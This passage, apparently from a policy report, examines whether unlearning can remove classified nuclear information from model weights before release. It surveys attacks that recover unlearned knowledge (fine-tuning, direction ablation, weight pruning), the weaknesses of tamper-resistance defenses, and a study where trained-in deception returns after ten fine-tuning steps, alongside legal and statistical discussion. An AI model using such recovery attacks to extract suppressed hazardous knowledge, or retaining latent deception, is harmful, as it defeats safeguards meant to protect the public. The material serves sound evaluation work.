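Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess better, so the tester gives the same fine-tuning to a reference model that never saw the archive. If the reference model's score rises only from 25 to 29 percent, better guessing can't explain the tested model's score of 65 percent.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. U has removed the answer if

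I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells about another. Imagine a second laboratory whose archive differs only in giving the Heron five coats instead of seven. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which laboratory had produced them.

A relearning test can show that this condition fails, but not that it holds. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering 800 of them might not uncover the rest. The facts must also be independent. If the number of coats follows from the thickness of the cork, a model could work out the untouched facts from the ones it was given, and the test would overstate what the weights held. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that, for the same reason, their method can't test whether a general skill is gone.

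### What the first tests recovered

Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, a version of WMDP without duplicate questions, and the birthdays of invented people. They applied three unlearning methods to each set, which were RMU, gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they allowed each method to reduce accuracy on retained material by at most 5 percent. The attack made up to six passes over 628 facts, and they tested the model on 157 others.

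For the three sets the model had learned in pretraining, the treated models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Unlike the 88 percent in the invented example, this figure compares final accuracies, so correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 70 percent and the treated one rose from 27 to 61.6 percent, Deeb and Roger's measure would be 88 percent, although only about 80 percent of the lost score had returned.

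Stronger unlearning did not stop fine-tuning from recovering knowledge. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so heavily that the model's accuracy on retained material fell to 25 percent, but fine-tuning still restored much of its accuracy on the dates.

They also checked the test itself on two other models. One had never seen the invented birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The other certainly still held the birthdays, because they had stored the birthdays in the first half of its layers and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy from 35 to 83 percent.

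Deeb and Roger had to add the birthdays to the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate for these facts stayed below 35 percent, close to guessing on a four-option test, though with RMU it was still high. The two low rates should encourage a laboratory that has fine-tuned a public model. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, but they tried only one dataset of this kind.

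Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) needed less data. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, they tested the copy of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had treated and published. RMU had cut the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which by design leaves out the hazardous material, raised it to 61.6 percent. A comparison model that had only learned to refuse such questions went back to 57.0 percent after the same fine-tuning, so on this test RMU protected the knowledge no better than refusal training did.

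Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about whether the model learned something new, but two of the other attacks involved no training. Cancelling certain directions in the model's activations raised accuracy to 64.7 percent without changing any weights. Deleting 0.9 percent of the weights raised it to 54.0 percent, and deleting weights is unlikely to add knowledge of biology. An attempt to read answers directly from the activations reached at most 31.8 percent, so a reviewer who relied on that test would have passed a model that still held nearly all the knowledge unlearning was supposed to remove.

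In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs based on public articles, which they had checked for direct answers to the test questions. Another language model graded the answers to 70 open questions from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after the fine-tuning, close to the original model's. The grades measure how relevant and useful an answer looks, which isn't quite the same as accuracy.

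In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made a model forget ten invented authors and then fine-tuned it on text that left out one book by each. The model produced the missing titles more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. Because the authors were invented, the model could have learned about them only from added training, so Deeb and Roger's encouraging result for fine-tuned facts doesn't always hold.

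Unlearned information was easier to recover when the training data had repeated it. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model eventually produced it in every test. With three repetitions it did so in 23 percent of tests, and with one it never did. A weapons archive repeats its facts, so it is more like the seven-repetition case.

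How much knowledge an attack appears to recover also depends on the test. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU-treated model's answers to multiple-choice questions but could not get it to complete sentences on the same subjects. Łucki and colleagues' scores are all for multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate how much an attacker could get the model to write out. But if the secret is as short as the number of coats, an attacker only needs the model to pick the right option.

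### Why the knowledge returns

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that sentence form matters more than subject when fine-tuning revives forgotten facts. Researchers had first assumed that fine-tuning revives such facts when its subject is close to theirs. The team took a Llama 2 model that had learned about the fictional writers in the TOFU benchmark and made it forget ten of them. They then tried to restore the ten names with either other questions about the same people, such as where they were born, or questions that asked for different writers' names in the same words as the forgotten questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same people restored nothing, while the questions about other people restored forgotten names within a few updates.

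One explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the phrases that many answers share, such as "The full name of the author is", and suppresses the names themselves much less. Training the model on any text with the same phrasing restores the phrases, and the model can then produce the names again. Reports from a weapons program tend to follow standard forms, so training on an unclassified report in the right format might restore classified details. A filter that looks for sensitive subjects would not flag that report.

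Yoon and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Before unlearning, they had another model reword the questions to be forgotten in many ways. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, the attack recovered no names, and the model kept more of its knowledge of the other authors. A laboratory could easily do this with its own forget set, but the result covers only one kind of attack on one kind of fact.

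Xiao and colleagues looked inside the network. As a model reads different texts, its activations vary in many directions. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along the dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reverses more than 90 percent of that change. From a simplified model of training, they derive an approximate rule:

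share recovered along a direction ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a constant, "variance" is how much the activations vary in that direction, and "steps" is the length of the attack. Suppose an attack is long enough to recover 95 percent along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would recover about 3 percent, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95. Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that more of the forgetting happens where it is slow to reverse.

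*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that making a model forget one person or brand can also damage its knowledge of others whose overlapping internal representations share directions, even when the two seem unrelated. Deliberately causing this damage, which the paper calls a proxy attack, doesn't directly threaten a secret because it destroys knowledge instead of recovering it. But Li, Zhu and colleagues warn that a simple repair of the damaged knowledge also revives what the model was supposed to forget. A laboratory that unlearned the Heron and then retrained the model on ordinary lacquer chemistry could undo part of the unlearning.

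### Defenses against relearning

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), which further trains a model that has already been through unlearning. Each round of training simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the attacked model would still be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. A second loss protects the model's other abilities. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

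Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. On the biology questions, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5 percent originally, 28.1 percent after TAR, and 35.2 percent on average after the attacks. The same attacks brought an RMU-treated model back to 64.9 percent. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

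The average also obscures weak spots. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against attacks that train only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training. They expect that developers can patch such gaps. But an attacker needs only one gap to recover a secret, so resistance to the best attack matters more than the average.

Later work makes such claims harder to accept. Deeb and Roger cite TAR's weakness against small added weights as a reason to doubt TAR. They also tested RepNoise, a rival defense that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text, using a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. After searching a wider range of attack settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the undefended model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes a broader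 claim in its title.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, found the same pattern with a behavior instead of a fact. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models to stop affirming things they had shown they knew to be false. Ten fine-tuning steps could restore most of the deception. The same steps were much less effective at producing deception on questions the original model had answered honestly, which suggests the old behavior had remained latent in the weights. Adding a TAR-style defense made the unlearning withstand the ten-step attack used in its training, but it took ten times as much computation per step and left the model worse at using its instructions.

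A different approach is to move what the model should keep into a new network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained one small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and copied the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference. So a treated model can produce nearly the same outputs as its reference and still hold the knowledge.

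In practice a laboratory may have no clean reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues copy an unlearned model instead. To save computing, the student network starts from a partly reset version of that model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The student is unchanged when α is zero and starts from scratch when α and β are both one. Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more training to restore the model's useful abilities. At its strongest, the method resisted 500-step attacks as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing that retraining required.

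That saving is modest, which weakens the main argument for erasing knowledge instead of retraining. The method's bigger advantage may be that it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, which would help a laboratory with a badly marked archive. The results were weaker on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Partial resetting slowed relearning of the WMDP material under seven kinds of attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small amount of text they used for copying, equal to 0.015 percent of the model's original training data.

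Knowledge of Korean is also easier to lose than a single number. Student models can learn examples that their teacher models memorized, so if a student relearns a language slowly, that doesn't show that a number such as "seven" wasn't passed on to it.

Xiao and colleagues report the strongest 2026 results among the defenses described here. They attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 80 percent of the unlearned facts, then tested it on the other 20 percent. The original model scored 57.6 percent on WMDP cybersecurity. Their full method reduced the score to 25.9 percent, and the attack raised it to 31.6 percent. Without the subtraction of dominant directions, the score was 20.2 percent before the attack and 37.2 percent after. A reviewer who saw only the pre-attack scores would therefore have chosen the model that had kept more of the knowledge.

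The table below shows the share returned for the biology results. Each pair of results on a Llama model comes from the same set of attacks.

| Method and model | Attack | Original score | After unlearning | After attack | Share of loss returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 10 unrelated examples | 64.4 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| RMU, Llama 3 8B | Average of 26 attacks, 500 steps by default | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
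| TAR, Llama 3 8B | Average of 26 attacks, 500 steps by default | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% |
| MLP Breaking, Llama 3.1 8B | 80% of the forgotten facts | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 85% |
| Xiao and colleagues' full method, Llama 3.1 8B | 80% of the forgotten facts | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 9% |

The models and question sets differ, so the table can't be used to rank TAR against the newest method, but it does show progress since 2024. The newest method brings the score down to 26.4 percent, about what guessing would give, with almost no loss of general knowledge. It may not hold up against attackers who have spent months looking for its weak spots, since RepNoise also looked good until other people tested it.

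### How large an attack?

Tamper resistance depends on how much data and computing an attacker has and how many attempts they make. A model that withstands 500 steps of an attack may still fail at 50,000. Even the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked were tested only up to 10,000 steps. However, those models were never trained on most of the dangerous text, so a longer attack has much less to uncover.

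Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computing it took to pretrain the model, because anyone with that much computing could train an unprotected model instead. This is reasonable for biology, where much of the literature is public, but not for RD. A foreign government can buy processors, but without the classified archive it cannot train an equivalent model, and the released weights may be its only source for the facts in them. There is therefore no obvious limit to how much computing it would use to recover those facts.

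Such an attack would take little computing power by a state's standards. The weapons laboratories' federated project needed only 180 processor-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 13 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. A government that used 10,000 similar processors for a year would have 87.6 million processor-hours, enough for nearly half a million such runs. It might also already know some of the unlearned facts or have similar documents from its own program.

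In defense of unlearning, Xiao and colleagues argue that some of the information may be unrecoverable however much computing an attacker uses. They reason that different texts push the weights in different ways along the minor directions, so the effects of training on related material largely cancel out. If so, an attacker who lacks the exact facts could not restore them with any amount of training. But this argument rests on the same simplified model of training as their formula, and they tested it only with limited attacks.

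An attacker also has no answer key to check the results against. If half a million runs give different numbers of coats for the Heron, the attacker has to decide which one to believe. Facts the attacker already knows would help, because runs that get those right are more likely to be right about the rest. Still, partial recovery is less useful without an answer key than you would expect from a benchmark score.

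### What would settle it

One successful attack is enough to show that a particular weights file still holds knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. For a fine-tuning attack to count as successful, the treated model would have to recover facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, and a reference model given the same fine-tuning would have to fail to produce them.

Convincing evidence of removal would take a much larger experiment, which could use invented facts. Before training, the laboratory would flip a coin to decide each of 1,000 made-up details, such as whether a fictional device has five coats or seven. It would put each detail in the archive as often as real secrets appear there, train the model, and then unlearn the details along with everything else. An independent team would receive the weights, 800 of the answers, and as much time and computing as a hostile state might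 use. It would then try to work out the other 200.

A team that guessed would get about 100 right, and only rarely more than 120. A team that got 140 would have shown that the knowledge was still there. But if the team stayed near 100 as its budget grew tenfold and then a hundredfold, and the treated model never relearned faster than the reference, that would be good evidence that the method removes facts of that kind.

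## Whether knowledge derivable from public sources counts as classified

A model that never trained on RD may still answer some weapons questions correctly, because the answers appear in open literature or can be derived from ordinary physics. When a model answers such a question after unlearning, a reviewer has to decide whether the answer is left over from the classified training data or is knowledge that anyone could have. Retraining without RD doesn't avoid the problem, since the new model can still derive facts.

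Whether a model's correct answer is good evidence of its source depends on the kind of fact. The number of coats on the Heron might be arbitrary, if its designers simply liked seven. Other facts follow from nature. If lacquer cracks when it is thinner than a certain limit, a good engineer can calculate that limit without seeing the archive. A model that keeps getting arbitrary facts right almost certainly learned them from the archive or from a leak, but a correct answer about the cracking limit is weak evidence of its source.

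### Born secret

Under the "born secret" reading of the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists. The Act's definition of Restricted Data (RD) covers "all data" on the listed subjects, with no exception for private authors or public sources. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply this reading to AI and think a developer could well be liable for communicating RD if its model assembled weapons information from public sources. They also suggest that open weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve such information from them. If a company can filter its model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret, but a laboratory that published weights would have no such filter.

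Under Energy Department regulations, the Director of Classification can keep new information in the Restricted Data (RD) category only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national security. The Director also considers whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would make the whole classification system less credible. The Director can't classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

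The regulation's phrase "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" is the closest it comes to a rule about derivable facts. Its drafters presumably had human experts in mind. If a public model gives the right answer at once, that might be evidence that the fact is readily apparent. The evidence is weaker if the model needs a thousand attempts and an expert has to pick out the correct answer.

### United States v. Progressive

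The born-secret reading came before a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for an article in the magazine *The Progressive* on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that all the information came from unclassified sources, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The government sued to stop publication. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, it argued that even Morland's own original work could be RD, because Congress had wanted such information to be "classified at birth". According to Zhang and Henderson, the government accepted that the underlying science was public but saw the danger in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

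Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the court issued a temporary restraining order on March 9. The court issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. Warren acknowledged that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but thought that a mistaken ruling in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". The injunction, quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, covered only information in the article that the Secretary of Energy had designated as Restricted Data, and was to last until a full trial.

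The government dropped the case before trial after other publications printed the secret, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Judge Warren had temporarily stopped a private writer from publishing a synthesis of public material, but his ruling does not bind other courts. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret reading is compatible with the First Amendment, or whether facts that are each public can become RD when someone combines them.

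A laboratory would gain little if courts answered those questions in favor of publishers. The First Amendment protects private speakers from the government, but it doesn't require the government to publish its own models. The questions matter more for the public models that a reviewer would compare with a laboratory's model.

### What people have derived from open sources

For the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They held security clearances throughout, because anything they worked out would have been born secret. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced a paper design from public sources, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government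 classified it.

These cases show that capable people could derive sensitive design knowledge long before AI could help them, but not that every secret can be derived. A credible design is one of many possible designs, so it wouldn't reveal the details of a particular American weapon. The same is probably true of a design that a model derives from public sources. A model's output is therefore strong evidence that its weights retain classified training data if it gives correct details of one device, but weak evidence if it gives only correct general principles.

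### Publication and the no-comment policy

Under section 1045.60 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data (RD), including on the internet, does not automatically declassify it. If a disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible, an Energy Department official will examine whether to declassify the information, and may decide not to.

Section 1045.65 forbids people with access to RD from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification of suspected RD in open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the publication. Suppose four websites give four different curing times for the Heron's lacquer. A reader who can't tell which is right has a one in four chance of choosing correctly. If a laboratory physicist says the third website is correct, the reader knows the answer, even though the physicist has mentioned only public information.

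Weights can do what the physicist did. A public model trained on all four websites might give each curing time a probability of about 25 percent. If fine-tuning on the archive raises the correct one to 90 percent, the model has learned which published claim is correct. That preference could remain after unlearning, and a search of the open literature would wrongly clear the model because every number it can produce is already online.

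Under the same section, laboratory staff who put potentially classified information from open literature into new matter must submit that matter for review. Training a model on public web text would plausibly count as doing this, so a laboratory can't assume a model is unclassified just because all its training data was public.

### Private information and the Secretary's signature

Under sections 1045.45 and 1045.90, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as RD. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, though the notice need not give details. Secrecy News (2001) reports that the department adopted these limits in 1998, after public interest groups criticized the idea of privately generated RD. In 2001 the department used this power on SILEX, a privately owned technology that could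 help enrich uranium. An official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision.

In practice, the department seems to treat private information as RD only once the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has signed. This is hard to reconcile with the born-secret reading, since information that is secret from birth shouldn't need a signature. If a member of the public uses a downloaded model to calculate the Heron's cracking limit, the result would not officially be RD until one of them signed, though publishing it could still be legally risky.

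A weapons laboratory can't rely on this, because the signature requirement applies to information that the government doesn't own, produce or control, and the laboratories work under government contracts. If laboratory staff ask the same downloaded model the same question, the answer is presumably government information, so it would count as RD from the start.

### A counterfactual test

One way to separate residue from legitimate knowledge is to ask what the model would have known without the classified training, as Triantafillou and colleagues do in defining untraining. A reviewer could put a set of classified questions to the treated model and to a reference model, and calculate for each question q

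excess(q) = Pr[treated model answers q correctly] − Pr[reference model answers q correctly]

Only the excess would count against release. Both models would need the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and time to reason. The table below gives invented results, in percent.

| Question about the Heron | Reference | Treated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the casing has lacquer at all | 97 | 96 | −1 |
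| Thickness below which the lacquer cracks | 58 | 61 | 3 |
| Number of coats | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Which of four published curing times is right | 27 | 81 | 54 |

The fourth row shows a leak. The average excess over the four questions is 14 points, but the same leak among 100 questions with no other excess would raise the average by only half a point. The reviewer therefore has to look at each question separately. Determining whether a gap as small as 3 points is real requires statistics.

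The excess also includes skills the model learned from the archive. For example, training might teach it a better way to calculate cracking limits, so that it derives more from public material than the reference can. It is right to count those results even though they do not appear in the archive, because the model would not have reached them without that training.

The choice of reference model can distort the result. If the reviewer uses the public base model, the excess will include whatever the treated model learned from the laboratory's unclassified documents. So the reference should also be trained on those documents. But if they include a few overlooked memos containing RD, the reference will learn that RD too, and the measured excess will be too small.

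One obvious objection is that a laboratory that has built a good reference could release the reference instead. The test is more useful if the laboratory builds one reference to check an unlearning method, then applies the method to many models. The laboratory could also use the test to check a retrained model for missed memos, with the public base model as a rough reference.

### How the test fits the rules

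The regulation applies regardless of what a reference model can answer. Under this stricter rule, a laboratory might have to withhold a model that reveals no more about weapons than a file anyone can download.

The stricter rule would also conflict with the no-comment policy. Suppose a public model answers "seven" when asked how many coats the Heron has, and a laboratory fine-tunes it. Under the stricter rule, the laboratory may release the result only if none of its answers are RD. If the released model still answers "seven", readers learn that seven is not the secret. If the laboratory changes the answer to "five", anyone who compares the two models learns that "seven" was worth removing. Under the counterfactual test, the model would keep the reference's answers, right or wrong, so its release would not reveal which are right.

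That argument holds only if people understand the rule. A foreign analyst might still trust an answer more because it came from a weapons laboratory's model. Officials may also reasonably object to publishing weights they know can produce a classified fact, even if publishing them adds nothing to what people could already find out.

The existing rules offer a slower way to do something similar. The Energy Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, using the same criteria as for new information. If public models reliably output a classified fact, reviewers could treat that as evidence that the fact is readily apparent and consider declassifying it. They might still keep it secret, because the criteria also include whether release would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon.

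### Running the comparison

The question set would be among the most sensitive documents in the laboratory, because it would put the important secrets in one list with the correct answers. Even without the answers, the questions would show which details matter. The test would have to run on classified systems, and outside researchers couldn't check the questions. A reviewer can copy an open model onto such a system, but can use a commercial model for comparison only if the company installs it there.

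The government is already moving towards classified tests of AI. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified benchmarking process for advanced models, according to the America First Policy Institute. A bill introduced in July would have the national laboratories test whether the largest developers' models can generate sensitive nuclear information, among other things (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Such a program could supply reference scores for public models, though neither measure deals with declassifying weights.

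Publishing the test results could reveal secrets. A score for each question would show which of a public model's answers are correct, which the no-comment policy forbids. A single overall score would reveal less, but an adversary could still use it to judge how far to trust the model on weapons questions. The safest option is to announce only that the model passed, though outsiders would have to take that on trust.

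The reference, a public model, may also produce RD during the test. If it correctly calculates the cracking limit on a laboratory computer, the output would be presumed classified. On a literal reading, the laboratory's copy of the weights would be too, although identical copies are on thousands of other computers. Staff couldn't publicly warn the developer. The Secretary could classify the information in writing, but the required notice might prompt people to look for it, so the department might well prefer to say nothing.

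The July bill could formalize this situation. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes generating restricted data. As KSL gives it, the definition has no exception for facts that a model works out by itself, so a reference model could cause an "incident" by answering a test question correctly.

### Models that derive more each year

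Recent work on encryption shows that AI can derive sensitive knowledge by reasoning. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though none that posed an immediate threat.

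Weapons physics is harder than cryptography to work out by reasoning alone. A mathematician can check an attack on a cipher by calculation, but some weapons knowledge depends on measurements from nuclear tests, which a model can't derive by reasoning. The encryption results are therefore better evidence about the derivable part of RD than about the rest. The law also differs, because cryptography has no equivalent of the born-secret rule, which may be why the administration made a request.

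Reports from mid-2026 connected official thinking about AI with nuclear secrecy. Their original source, a June 30 Agence France-Presse story carried as Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026), quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that the capabilities of advanced models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was comparing their power, and there is no known public plan to extend the RD system to AI models in general. The government used export controls that month. A June 12 directive restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the Commerce Department lifted it less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). VandeHei describes a less formal control, in which the National Security Agency examines unreleased models and sometimes slows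 them down.

As public models improve, the result of a counterfactual test will depend on the year of the reference model. Suppose that in 2027 a treated model answers 61 percent of the questions and its reference model answers 40 percent, so the treated model fails by 21 points. By 2030 the best public model might answer 75 percent. The laboratory could then argue that releasing its old weights would reveal nothing new, even though it had removed nothing more from them.

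Comparing the treated model with a reference of the same age and design shows whether the archive left a trace in the weights. Comparing it with the best public model shows roughly how much a release would add to what people can already find out. A public model with a higher total score may still lack information that the treated model contains. For example, it may do better on cracking limits but be unable to give the number of coats the Heron has. Better reasoning won't reveal an arbitrary choice, so questions about such choices are the most reliable test for residue and will remain so as models improve.

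## Whether anyone can certify that a network lacks specific knowledge

Even a good counterfactual test covers only a particular list of questions. Before publishing weights, a reviewer would want to certify more broadly that nobody who downloads them will extract the listed secrets, even with prompts and attacks that no tester tried.

### What a certificate would have to state

Nobody can test the claim "this model knows no RD", because it names neither the facts nor the attacker. A testable certificate would have to say which facts it covers, what the attacker has, how much the attacker can spend, and how confident the reviewer is. For example:

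*An attacker who holds the weights, already knows 800 of the 1,000 listed facts and uses up to 100,000 processor-hours can determine at most 5 more of the other 200 than the same attacker could with the reference model (95 percent confidence).*

Changing any part of this changes how useful the certificate is. The allowance of 5 facts might be acceptable for coats of lacquer but far too high for the most important details of a weapon.

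### What each test can show

Direct questioning is the easiest test to run. If the treated model reliably gives the number of coats on the Heron and the reference can't, the treated model has failed and the reviewer can stop. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a model that has only learned to refuse such questions also passes.

Adversarial prompting searches for wordings that get around a refusal or draw out knowledge that plain questions miss. MLex (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, found every model it tested still vulnerable to such prompts, although getting past the safeguards took 40 times as long as two years earlier. Those models still contained the knowledge they refused to share, so the result doesn't show that prompting will recover unlearned knowledge. But it suggests that a pass on such a test mainly reflects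 how long the testers tried.

Fine-tuning tests catch suppressed knowledge that prompts miss, but a pass covers only the data, settings and number of steps that the testers used.

Membership inference can help check whether unlearning has removed a memo's influence, but the tester needs similar documents that the model never saw for comparison. DARE UK's guidance on releasing models trained on confidential records, *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), advises setting some data aside at the start and never giving it to the people who train the model. A laboratory cannot do this if it has already trained the model on its whole Heron archive.

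This test's average accuracy can look reassuring even when some training documents can be identified. Suppose half of 1,000 memos were in the training data, and an attacker identifies 10 of those with certainty but can only guess about the other 990. The attacker will be right about 505 times, or 50.5 percent, which looks like chance. DARE UK therefore recommends also measuring how many documents an attack identifies when it is allowed very few false alarms. In its experiments, this measure revealed significant weaknesses in some models that had looked safe on average.

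Even a perfect result would cover single documents, not facts that many documents share.

A reviewer can also inspect the network's internal representations, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read answers from the network's activations. If the number of coats follows no pattern across devices, and a probe trained on some devices can read the number for others, the information is in the network. If the probe fails, the network may still store the information in a form that this probe can't read, as apparently happened with the RMU-treated copy of Zephyr.

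### No leaks in 10,000 questions

Suppose reviewers ask a model 10,000 independent questions and see no leaks. If each question has a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

If a network answers a large number of questions, n, without a leak, the upper bound on its leak rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 such answers, the true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out 3 in 10,000. At that rate, someone who asked a million questions would get about 300 leaks. Lowering the bound to one leak per million questions would take about three million answers without a leak, which is feasible for an automated test.

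The calculation assumes that the attacker's questions are like the reviewers', but a real attacker can search for the questions most likely to reveal the number of coats. If only one prompt in a trillion reveals it, three million random questions will almost certainly miss that prompt. Someone with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make "seven" more likely, and may find it. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who retrains the model, because the reviewers never tested the retrained version.

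The questions also have to be independent. If reviewers reword 100 questions in 100 ways each, the 10,000 results may be closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound could be nearly 3 percent. Sampling facts adds more uncertainty. If a classification guide lists 20,000 facts and reviewers find no leaks among 500 chosen at random, up to 0.6 percent of the full list, or about 120 facts, could still leak.

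A laboratory could also pass by testing many versions of a model. Suppose it makes 20 versions, each of which leaks on 3 in 10,000 questions. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing the 10,000-question test, so if the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. DARE UK expects that some researchers will have to retrain a model several times before it passes. A reviewer would need to know how many versions had failed and set a stricter test to allow for them.

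For a short fact, a reviewer with the weights can calculate the exact probability of "seven" after a given prompt instead of asking repeatedly. This removes the sampling error for that prompt, but not the uncertainty about other prompts. When an answer requires long reasoning, reviewers still have to sample. Suppose a treated model calculates the Heron's cracking limit correctly 61 percent of the time and its reference model does so 58 percent of the time. Reviewers would need about 4,200 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level.

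### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning comes with a proof, which could cover attacks that nobody has tried. The proof uses the same inequality as untraining, with limits ε and δ. The definition in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) requires the inequality to hold for every possible forget set, but allows the reference to come from any procedure that uses only the retained data. The reference doesn't have to be a good model, so an unlearning procedure that replaced every weight with a random number would satisfy the definition perfectly.

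Certified unlearning has one advantage over ordinary differential privacy for RD. If the laboratory puts all forty Heron reports in the forget set, a single ε covers them together, whereas a per-record privacy guarantee would weaken with each additional report. But the certificate does not cover a forty-first report the laboratory overlooked.

Certified methods typically move the weights towards where retraining would have put them, then add enough noise to hide the remaining difference. To choose the amount of noise, the developer must know how large that difference could be. Most methods get this limit by assuming that the training loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped, often with a single lowest point), so that leaving out a few documents moves the lowest point by a limited amount. A neural network's loss has many low points, and leaving out one document might lead training to a different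 one.

Few methods avoid this assumption. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero, trains on the retain set with added noise, and then fine-tunes without noise. It works for any loss function but, according to the paper, becomes harder to use on models with very many parameters, and large language models have billions.

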